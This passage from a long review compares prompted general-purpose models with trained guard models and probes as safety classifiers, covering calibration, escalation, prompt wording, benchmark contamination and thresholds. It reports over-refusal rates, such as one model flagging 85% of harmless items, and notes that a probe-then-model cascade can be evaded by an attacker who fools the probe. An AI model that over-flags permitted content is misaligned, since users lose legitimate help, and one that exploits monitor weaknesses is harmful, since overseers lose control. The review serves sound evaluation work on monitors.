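| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
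| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% |

Neither paper explains the gap, which could come from different prompt templates or different ways of sorting scores into bins. The false-alarm and miss rates that Liu and colleagues publish for Llama Guard 3 imply error rates of 13.0%, 10.7% and 9.6% on these three datasets. Their ECE is higher than the error rate on all three, which overconfidence alone can't produce, so the other paper's lower ECEs are easier to reconcile with a guard that is mainly overconfident. WildGuard also ranks above Llama Guard 3 in the first audit but below it in the second, where Llama Guard 3's ECE averages 9.5% over seven datasets and WildGuard's averages 10.9%. Comparing a guard's ECE from one paper with a general-purpose model's ECE from another is therefore very weak evidence of which is better calibrated.

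Newer guards are not better calibrated than older ones in the second audit. Calibration error averages 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. *Safety Reconstructed* uses Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, so some of Qwen3Guard's error may come from a stricter standard than the one used to label the data. Llama Guard 4 has a more serious problem. Its log loss averages 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.69 for a classifier that gives every message a 50% chance of being harmful. Log loss is highest for confident mistakes, so Llama Guard 4 must be making some errors with near-total certainty.

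Guards may be this certain partly because they react to single phrases. When the researchers revealed XSTest requests to a guard a tenth at a time, its score often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an alarming phrase appeared, even in harmless requests. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the message and measures how well a language model fills the gaps when the prompt labels the message "safe" and when it labels it "unsafe". The difference between the two serves as the logit gap, so every hidden word contributes to the score. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the thirteen guards tested, at 8.75%, but this was less than a percentage point below Llama Guard 3.

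### Safety-Flag: both designs on the same items

Hu built Safety-Flag to compare general-purpose models directly with guard models. It draws about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven public datasets, for a total of about 1,400. The items include requests to chatbots, chatbot responses, online dialogues, statements about social groups and descriptions of everyday moral conduct. Hu converted each item's original label to "flag" or "do not flag".

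Six general-purpose models received the same instruction, to answer (A) to flag the item or (B) not to, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Hu's main measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. The table's last two columns show each model's error rate on the items it decides alone, first when it escalates nothing and then when it escalates the half with the lowest confidence.

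| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Best temperature | ECE after scaling | Errors, no escalation | Errors, half escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.6% | 5.9 | 3.8% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.8% | 6.2 | 3.7% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.5% | 8.1 | 5.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.7% | 5.7 | 3.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
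| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.7% | 2.7 | 4.8% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 9.0 | 11.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

The models err in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless items, including someone's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children don't belong in public schools. The error rates varied little when Hu repeated the tests with three random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

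For three of the models, ECE is within about one point of the error rate. Gemma-2-9B, for example, is wrong 17.3% of the time and has an ECE of 16.8%. A model with the same error rate and near-100% confidence on every item would have almost the same ECE, so for these three models ECE mostly measures accuracy. OLMo-2-7B has a low ECE because its confidence is lower, but it is wrong on nearly a third of the items.

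Hu's main figures also pool the seven datasets, which lets errors on one offset errors on another. OLMo-2-7B has a pooled ECE of 12.7%, but its ECE is 3.9% on Aegis and 44.6% on BeaverTails, where it misses 94% of harmful items.

The confidence that the models wrote as a number from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than their token probabilities in every case. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 8.6% with written confidence and 19.5% with token probabilities. But written confidence was worse in every case at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so token probabilities remain the better choice for deciding what to escalate. Agreement among five sampled answers did worse than token probabilities for all six models.

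Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, across 20 random splits. These conditions are close to ideal because both halves come from the same seven datasets in the same proportions. Liu and colleagues' XSTest temperatures show that little of the gain may remain when the labelled examples and the traffic come from different sources.

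Escalating half the items helped every model more than escalating at random, but the size of the benefit varied widely. Escalation removed about two thirds of the errors from the items that Qwen2.5-32B kept, but less than a quarter from those that OLMo-2-7B kept.

Hu also calculates which of three models would have the lowest expected loss at different levels of prevalence and different weights for a miss. OLMo-2-7B does best in five of the fifteen combinations, all with harmful content at 10% or less, but in each of those five a classifier that never flags anything would have an even lower loss. If 1% of messages are harmful and both errors are weighted equally, the expected loss per message is 0.10 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.01 for never flagging.

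### Whether guard models are better calibrated

Hu ran four guards on six of the seven datasets, leaving out the one on everyday morality because the guards' policies don't cover it. Each guard used its own template. The table gives averages over the six datasets, rounded to the nearest per cent. The error rate is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates, since about half the items in the datasets are harmful.

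| Classifier | False alarms | Misses | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 8% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 23% | 19% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 11% | 25% | 20% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11% | 50% | 31% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 9% | 46% | 35% |
| **Guards** | | | | |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% | 12% | 9% |
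| Aegis | 19% | 17% | 18% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% | 20% | 16% |
| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% | 27% | 18% |

Hu concludes that guard models raise fewer false alarms and are better calibrated than general-purpose models, with an average ECE of about 13% against 20.5%. The guards' average excludes WildGuard's and Aegis's results on the datasets that share their names, where the training data overlapped with the test data. The individual rows for those two guards still include these results, which may make both look better than they are.

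Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the general-purpose average falls to about 17%, and the guards' advantage shrinks from more than seven points to about four. The guards raise few false alarms but have more misses, 28% on average compared with 18% for the general-purpose models.

A developer picks one model, so the best model of each design matters more than the averages. WildGuard made about 30 fewer errors than Qwen2.5-32B on roughly 1,200 items, and its ECE was 9% against 14%. Accuracy explains only part of the gap in ECE, since Qwen2.5-32B's ECE is nearly as high as its error rate, while WildGuard's is about three quarters of its error rate. Aegis's ECE is less than half its error rate, so its confidence drops on many of the items it gets wrong.

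The order reverses for escalation. Qwen2.5-32B had an area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better) of 0.048, compared with 0.069 for WildGuard, although the Qwen2.5-32B figure also includes the morality items. The comparison is only a rough guide to what a larger prompted model can do, because Qwen2.5-32B has four times as many parameters as the typical guard here, and Hu ran it on different datasets under slightly different technical conditions.

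After temperature scaling, the general-purpose models have ECEs between 3.5% and 11.8%, which are lower than the guards' but not directly comparable. The scaling used about 700 labelled items, and the guards ran as released. The scaled figures also come from pooling all seven datasets, while the guards' figures are averages of separate results. A fair test would fit a temperature to every classifier on the same items. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading of Safety-Flag is that small guards are somewhat better calibrated than small general-purpose models when neither is corrected.

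### Effects of the prompt on the audit

Each general-purpose result above comes from one wording of one instruction. Hu checked how much this matters by testing four of the models on three datasets with two changes, a reworded policy and a swap of the letters for "flag" and "do not flag".

Rewording the policy changed some error rates substantially, but in 11 of 12 cases it did not change the direction of error, meaning whether a model raises more false alarms than misses. Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 49% on XSTest, with almost no increase in misses, and from 68% to 45% on requests from the WildGuard dataset. OLMo-2-7B's miss rate on the morality items fell from 80% to 50%. The other two models' rates changed by no more than about five percentage points. Random variation between runs was too small to explain the larger shifts.

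Swapping the letters did more damage:

| Model and dataset | Original: false alarms / misses | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, morality | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard requests | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, morality | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard requests | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% |

Moving the "flag" option from (A) to (B) makes OLMo-2-7B go from missing most immoral conduct to flagging most innocent conduct. Its apparent leniency was partly a bias toward answering (B).

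These results weaken the comparison with guards. Llama-3.1-8B raises the general-purpose average the most, but it is also among the models most sensitive to wording, and either change would have made it look much better on two of the datasets. Hu didn't report ECE for the altered prompts, but a model that stops making half of its false alarms is very unlikely to keep the same match between confidence and accuracy. A developer who edits an instruction should therefore refit the temperature. The guards ran only with their own templates, so Safety-Flag doesn't show whether they are more robust to such changes.

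### What training on labels changes

Guards and general-purpose models differ in much more than training on safety labels. They start from different base models and use different prompts. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, removed one of these differences by starting every classifier from the same Qwen3 models. They prompted each model as it was, then trained two new versions on 500 labelled examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset. One version learned by ordinary fine-tuning to give the correct label directly. The other learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching the correct label after written reasoning. The team tested all three on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest, which neither version had trained on. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, gave these results:

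| Qwen3-8B | OpenAI Moderation: error rate | ECE | XSTest: error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 18.2% | 17.3% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 11.9% | 3.9% | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 11.2% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 13.5% |

Fine-tuning on labels improved calibration far more than accuracy, and most of the improvement carried over to XSTest. The same was true of the smaller models. This is better evidence for trained classifiers than Safety-Flag provides, since a stronger base model can't explain the improvement.

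Reinforcement learning on the same labels reached similar accuracy, but its ECE stayed almost as high as its error rate, so labels alone don't produce calibration. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises log loss on the verdict, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the verdict was right.

The team traced the problem to the written reasoning. They sampled 64 answers per item from the untrained models, and on the moderation data at least 94% of the verdicts had a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning can only favour some of a model's answers over others, and hardly any of these answers had less confident verdicts. The team also replaced a model's reasoning about one item with reasoning from another item that had led to the opposite verdict. On the moderation data, the model switched its verdict in 92% to 100% of cases and was still almost certain. Adding a small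 penalty for confidence in wrong verdicts during training cut the eight-billion-parameter model's ECE from 10.7% to 7.1%.

Hu fitted one temperature per model on about 700 labelled items, which brought most of the general-purpose models to an ECE between 3.5% and 5.1%. Yaldiz and colleagues achieved about the same ECE on matching data by fine-tuning on 500 items. The models and datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a developer with a few hundred good labels may not need to train a classifier to get usable probabilities. Fine-tuning also made Qwen3-8B more accurate, which temperature scaling cannot do.

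### Larger and newer models

The five general-purpose models in Hu's main ranking have seven to nine billion parameters and date from early 2025 or before. They are similar in size to the guard models, but a developer who chooses prompting can usually use a much stronger model.

Hu tested three further models for reference. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini made errors on 15.3% of items and had an ECE of 14.6%, so it was about as overconfident as a model can be at that accuracy. The newer gpt-5.4-mini was slightly more accurate, but Hu reports no ECE for it because its token probabilities were unavailable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons before answering, did surprisingly well, with an ECE of 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the original, and a false-alarm rate of 17% instead of 85%. Its ECE was well below its error rate of 18.5%, so its confidence after reasoning was not always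 close to 100%. Yaldiz and colleagues' finding may therefore not hold for every reasoning model.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the confidence of larger commercial models indicates when their verdicts are wrong. They prompted GPT, Gemini and some open models to moderate the texts in OpenAI's dataset and 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. On text, token probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.91 for gpt-4.1-mini. On video, both fell to 0.85, and one Gemini model dropped from 0.83 to 0.62. Asking the models to reason in writing before giving a verdict raised their confidence and harmed calibration, so the team left those results out.

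They also trained a small second model to predict errors from the token probabilities, the written confidence and two extra answers that let the moderator call the evidence or the policy inconclusive. For GPT-4o-mini on text, this raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.93. The reported savings of up to 71% are too high, because the cost formula removes each caught error from the list of misses and then subtracts its cost again. With each error counted once, escalation for GPT-4o-mini costs only a few per cent less than accepting every verdict, partly because the team prices a human review at 64% of the cost of an undetected error. On a platform where misses are far more expensive than reviews, the same predictions would save much more.

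Safety-Flag uses its strongest general-purpose models only to check its labels. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items from six of the datasets without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at kappas of 0.89 and 0.87, which on a balanced sample means matching about 95% and 93% of them. Agreement was lowest on the 25 Aegis items, at 0.68 and 0.61, though the two models agreed with each other there at 0.91. Either some of the Aegis labels are wrong or the two models share a standard for what is unsafe that differs from the one behind the labels. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a similar kappa, 0.86, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and human labellers on whether a response gave harmful help.

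None of these figures measures calibration, but the error rates limit how overconfident the models could have been. Even if GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had assigned 100% confidence to all 150 verdicts, their ECEs would have been only about 5% and 7%, lower than any guard's average ECE in Safety-Flag. The comparison is loose because the sample is small and the mix of items differs. A low ECE also wouldn't help with escalation if every verdict had 100% confidence, because a reviewer couldn't use the scores to find the one in fifteen or twenty that is wrong.

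## Accuracy comparisons on labelled data

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 500 labelled examples improved its calibration more than its accuracy. Larger comparisons also find modest accuracy gains from training, at least on public benchmarks. On those benchmarks, a capable general-purpose model with a written instruction scores within a few points of the best guard models. Training helps more when the classifier must be small or the task is specialised. Many published gaps are so narrow that a different test set, policy text or threshold would reverse them.

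### The same model before and after training

gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight general-purpose model, so scoring both shows roughly what the training added. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) does this, and adds gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard.

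| Model | Trained to apply policies | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat | Every policy right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Yes | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yes | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | Yes | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | No | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |

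Training raised F1 by about 2.5 points for the larger gpt-oss model and about 4 for the smaller one. Without this training, gpt-5-thinking scored lower than gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on the moderation set but 1.7 points higher on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat gap is tiny in practice. It amounts to about a dozen verdicts if about 360 of the 5,100 test messages are toxic and each model makes as many false alarms as misses.

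The last column shows a bigger effect. In this internal test, each model received several policies at once and scored only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them, which magnifies small differences. With five policies and independent errors, scores of 46.3% and 32.5% would mean about 86% and 80% accuracy on each policy. The test also uses OpenAI's own labels, and training rewarded agreement with the company's experts, so part of the gain may come from learning how those experts read a policy.

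Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, tested eight prompted general-purpose models and nine guards on the same five datasets. The prompted models' average F1 scores ranged from 82.9% to 86.7%, and the best guards reached 85.6%. Two of the guards share a base model with a prompted model. Qwen3Guard-8B, trained on about 1.19 million labelled samples, scored 85.6%, and prompted Qwen3-8B scored 85.0%. Llama Guard 3 scored 78.9%, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.9%. Llama Guard 3 did well on OpenAI's moderation set (79.2%) and badly on Aegis (64.9%), as expected of a guard whose training labels set a narrower standard than the benchmark's.

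The smallest Qwen3Guard, a trained classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 84.5%, almost the same as a prompted Qwen2.5 model 120 times as large. For a company that screens every message, the smaller size is a good reason to train a classifier, even if it is no more accurate.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues trained general-purpose models on a much smaller set of 1,275 difficult prompts (*Paved with True Intents*, 2026). Six students labelled the prompts as safe or harmful and wrote one sentence for each on what the user wanted. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B to write the intent followed by the label. They also trained Llama by reinforcement learning, with a reward that required the right label and favoured intents that matched the students'.

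| Classifier | Mean F1, five benchmarks | Mean F1, XSTest and OpenAI set only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 74.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompted | 80.2% | 84.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuned | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, best existing guard | 80.9% | 79.9% |

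The right-hand column leaves out three benchmarks that overlap with the team's development data. The students' prompts came from the same collection as the WildGuard test set, and the team used other portions of ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 to choose among trained versions. On the other two benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning made both models slightly worse. Reinforcement learning still raised Llama by five points and put it ahead of GPT-5.4, so this gain doesn't depend on the overlap. It is the best evidence here that a small trained model can beat a much stronger prompted one, though it comes from only two benchmarks.

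### How much labelled data training needs

Fine-tuning a model on a thousand or so labels may improve its accuracy less than a better prompt would. In a preliminary test on held-out data, Ferrao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 63.1% when prompted for a label alone. Fine-tuning it on labels raised this to 66.8%, but asking the original model to reason first gave 68.7%. Fine-tuning on intents as well as labels gave 75.0%. Student annotators spent a median of 57 seconds on each annotation, or about 31 hours in total at that pace, so the written intents took little time for the improvement they brought.

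Label quality also affected accuracy. The students disagreed with the collection's original labels on 27.5% of the prompts. The same model, trained on the same prompts, reached a held-out F1 of 80.0% with the original labels, 81.1% with the students' labels and 82.2% with the students' intents. The prompts were deliberately borderline, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), so relabelling an ordinary dataset would probably change less.

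Some methods need very few labelled examples. Yang and colleagues propose one that compares how likely a model is to open its reply with a refusal and how likely it is to open with an agreement. The method uses labelled prompts only to choose the opening phrases, so a few dozen are enough. With Qwen2.5-72B it reached a mean F1 of 86.1%, slightly above the 84.9% from asking the model directly, but with Qwen3-8B it scored almost six points lower than asking directly.

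Probes can also adapt with little data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, first trained probes on synthetic examples written by GPT-4o to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The team didn't give its fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes make better use of them.

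OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. Alfano and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse probe on just over a million labelled chunks of agents' work, a scale that is affordable only because a language model writes the labels. The probe's accuracy was still rising at that size, with no clear plateau.

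What labelled examples cover can matter more than how many there are. Kramár and colleagues trained a standard attention probe on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, most of them near a million tokens. Adding long examples to the training data cut the miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks with no training for the task. A smaller prompted model, Flash Lite, missed 55%, so prompting doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work on unfamiliar inputs.

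Held-out examples from the training distribution may not reveal how poorly a classifier handles unfamiliar attacks. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Some classifiers were small separate models, while others retrained only the final layers of the large model they were protecting. On held-out synthetic data, the partly retrained models had a loss as high as that of much smaller models, so a developer relying on that data would have chosen the wrong classifier. The partly retrained models did far better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which the researchers attribute to the larger model underneath.

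### Monitors at low false-alarm rates

At a false-alarm rate of one harmless conversation in a hundred, the most that some monitors are allowed, the best language-model classifier in McKenzie and colleagues' study caught 55% of high-stakes conversations and the best probe caught 43%. Prompted models of 27 and 70 billion parameters also ranked conversations by risk most accurately overall. The test was easier than live traffic because GPT-4o labelled the conversations and the team discarded the ambiguous ones.

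Kramár and colleagues scored probes and prompted Gemini models on nine test sets, four of harmless prompts and five of attacks. Their main measure is a weighted average of the nine error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The last column below shows the unweighted average of the same rates.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Misses, short attacks | Weighted error | Plain average |
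|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 2.21% | 12.8% |
| Probe with lowest plain average | 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 2.50% | 9.4% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 3.71% | 20.9% |

The paper claims that the probe in the third row outperforms all the language models, but this holds only if every test set counts equally. By the paper's own weighted error, the probe comes behind Flash and Pro. The comparison also favoured the probes, because the team tuned each probe's threshold to the weighted error on validation data and kept the best of 100 training runs, while the prompted models simply returned a verdict. The error bars are too wide to show whether the probes or the prompted models are more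 accurate, but the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Alfano and colleagues report the largest lead for a trained monitor. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in validation data, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and a prompted Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, caught 72.7%. The labels favour the probe because a language model labelled the training and test data in the same way, using several calls per chunk. The probe learned from a million of these labels, while Kimi K3 had only one call and a written policy. On a separate set of single cybersecurity requests, the prompted models were slightly better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. Those requests are also much shorter than the agent sessions the probe trained on, so the change of labels may not be the only reason its lead disappeared.

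Combining a trained monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more can work better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe, or a model with one retrained layer, as a first stage, and ran a full-size trained classifier only on what that stage passed on. This cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy, and at some settings the pair was slightly more accurate than the full-size classifier alone.

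A cheap, weaker filter can improve the accuracy of an expensive classifier by screening its prompts. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, and the filter sends it 99% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are unrelated, the pair catches 0.99 × 90%, or 89.1%, of harmful prompts and flags 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%, of harmless ones. The developer can then lower the classifier's threshold and catch more harmful prompts than the classifier alone, at the original 1% false-alarm rate. If the filter instead passes on every harmless prompt that the classifier would flag, the false-alarm rate stays at 1% and the filter only saves money.

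A prompted model can serve as the second stage of a classifier, after a probe. When Kramár and colleagues sent Flash only the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain, the combined system had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though here too the error bars overlap. This setup is vulnerable to an attacker who learns to fool the probe, because a prompt that the probe confidently passes never reaches the prompted model.

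### Benchmark contamination

A classifier trained on test items can answer them from memory. If a share q of the test leaked and the classifier is right on a share a of new items, its measured accuracy is a + q(1 − a). If a is 85% and a fifth of the test leaked, measured accuracy is 88%, an increase of three points, which is larger than most of the gaps between leading classifiers.

Contamination can affect both designs. A guard's developer may include a public dataset in the training mix, and a general-purpose model may have been trained on the same dataset from the web. OpenAI's moderation set has been public since 2022 and ToxicChat since 2023. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they can't rule out contamination.

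A guard can have an advantage on its maker's benchmark even if no test item leaked. The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuard and the WildGuard test set, and NVIDIA made the Aegis datasets and the Nemotron guards. In Ferrao and colleagues' comparison, WildGuard ties for the highest score on the WildGuard test set, and Nemotron scores highest on Aegis 2.0. Nemotron is 0.6 points behind GPT-5.4 over all five benchmarks, and 2.1 points behind when Aegis 2.0 is excluded. The likely cause of the advantage is that each guard follows the same labelling standard as its maker's benchmark.

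Choosing the best of many trained versions inflates scores more mildly. Ferrao and colleagues used different samples to train ten versions of a classifier that learned by comparing good and bad statements of intent. The version they selected for the main comparison averaged 81.2%, but all ten averaged 79.5%, barely above the 79.2% of the simpler model they had started from. Prompted models get the same advantage when a team tries several prompts and reports the best. In this study, the team could choose from four prompts for the open models but had only one for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

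### Choosing the policy text

A prompted model's score depends partly on who writes its instruction. Artificial Analysis tested guards and prompted models on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from the WildGuard test set and 450 from XSTest. It ran every language model at temperature 0 and averaged the F1 scores from the three datasets with equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts about as much as eleven from ToxicChat. NVIDIA, whose guards were in the test, was a partner, though Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently.

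In that test, gpt-oss-safeguard received a full policy with definitions, nine kinds of violation and six worked examples. The policy explicitly allowed harmless mentions of sensitive topics, which is what XSTest checks. The ordinary gpt-oss models received only a short instruction to decide whether a safety guardrail should block the content. Any difference in results could therefore come from the prompt as easily as from the training, and Artificial Analysis rightly presents its gpt-oss results as exploratory.

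Scores for the same model vary widely from study to study:

| Model and dataset | F1 in OpenAI | F1 in Ferrao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, OpenAI moderation set | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI moderation set | 80.4% | 77.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, ToxicChat | 79.3% | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ToxicChat | 76.7% | 64.1% |

OpenAI used its internal policies for the moderation set and a short prompt adapted from them for ToxicChat. With other instructions, both models score lower and the benefit of training shrinks from about 2.5 points to half a point or less. The two studies may also have used different versions of ToxicChat, which could explain part of the drop on that dataset but not why the benefit also disappears on the moderation set.

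The gap can be much wider when the benchmark and the classifier use different definitions of harm. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples. Most were fragments of web text that counted as unsafe if an automated toxicity score exceeded 0.5. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 82.9% in OpenAI's test but 38.0% in this one, where it caught only a quarter of the unsafe samples. It flagged 9% of the profanity, while an NVIDIA guard whose category list includes profanity flagged 85%. A model applying a policy that permits swearing would be correct not to flag it, but this benchmark would count that as a miss.

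Trained guards seem to do better than prompted general-purpose models at applying specialised rules. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated more than 100,000 test items from over 150 real policy documents in areas such as finance, law and education. They compared 18 guards and moderation services with a system built on a prompted GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the highest F1 in all three parts of the social media domain, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. In the other nine categories it scored lower than Granite Guardian 3B, a small guard from IBM. The gap was 1 point in cybersecurity and 17 in education. A fuller prompt might close some of the gap, depending on how many of each domain's rules GPT-4o had already been given.

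Commercial moderation systems can disagree widely. On the same data, Granite Guardian 3B flagged 86% of the harmful finance items, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged none.

### Comparing classifiers at one threshold

Qwen3Guard labels some items "controversial", and the evaluator decides how strict the guard is by counting them as safe or unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted them as unsafe, which gave Qwen3Guard a recall of 84.0%, the highest of the 14 guards. Counting them as safe would have cut the recall calculated from the same outputs to 46.8%, the tenth highest, and raised precision from 68.8% to 89.1%.

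Ranking by recall, as that study does, also rewards indiscriminate flagging. A program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and rank first. Because 54.7% of the samples are unsafe, its F1 would be 70.7%, higher than eight of the 14 guards scored.

Comparing detection rates can mislead when thresholds were set on a different dataset, because the monitors' false-alarm rates may no longer match. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's threshold on their own validation data, aiming for 1% false alarms, and then applied it to the single cybersecurity requests. The probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 57.6%, but the probe also flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests, while Kimi K3 flagged one. Across all false-alarm rates below 10%, Kimi K3 scored marginally higher, by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

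A fairer comparison gives both classifiers the same false-alarm rate. This is possible even when the prompted model returns only "safe" or "unsafe". If it flags 2% of harmless messages, the evaluator can adjust the guard model's threshold until it also flags 2%, then compare how many harmful messages each one catches. The number of harmless messages limits how precisely the rates can be matched. With 750 harmless messages, a 2% rate means 15 false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.3%.

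## Experiments that reword the instructions or the content

Changing a few words in the instruction can change how often a prompted general-purpose model raises false alarms, as moving the threshold does for a guard model, but often without the developer knowing. For example, Hu's reworded policy roughly halved Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on one dataset.

Rewording the instruction and rewording the content cause different problems. A developer can keep using one instruction, so sensitivity to its wording doesn't make a running classifier inconsistent. But the classifier's strictness still depends partly on an arbitrary choice of wording, and a small later edit may change it. This hardly concerns guard models, which normally keep the template from their training. Developers can't control how users phrase their requests, so every classifier, including guard models, has to handle many wordings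 of the same request.

Both kinds of experiment have to preserve meaning, because changing what the policy means should change verdicts. However, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that models acting as judges seldom adjust to a definition of safety that differs from their prior standard.

### Twelve wordings of one instruction

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested twelve versions of an instruction asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether answers were harmful. The answers came from six models that had each responded to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, so each version produced about 2,400 verdicts.

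Zhang wrote twelve instructions for the judge, all of which defined a harmful response as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the harmful behaviour. Under half of them, the judge had to split the response into claims and check each one. Under the rest, it had to apply a rubric to the whole response. Half of each group gave the judge an expert persona, and the others used neutral language, so each of the four combinations had three wordings. The table gives the share of responses that Claude classified as harmful, averaged over the six models.

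| Instruction | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, persona | 6.6% | 5.7% | 15.8% |
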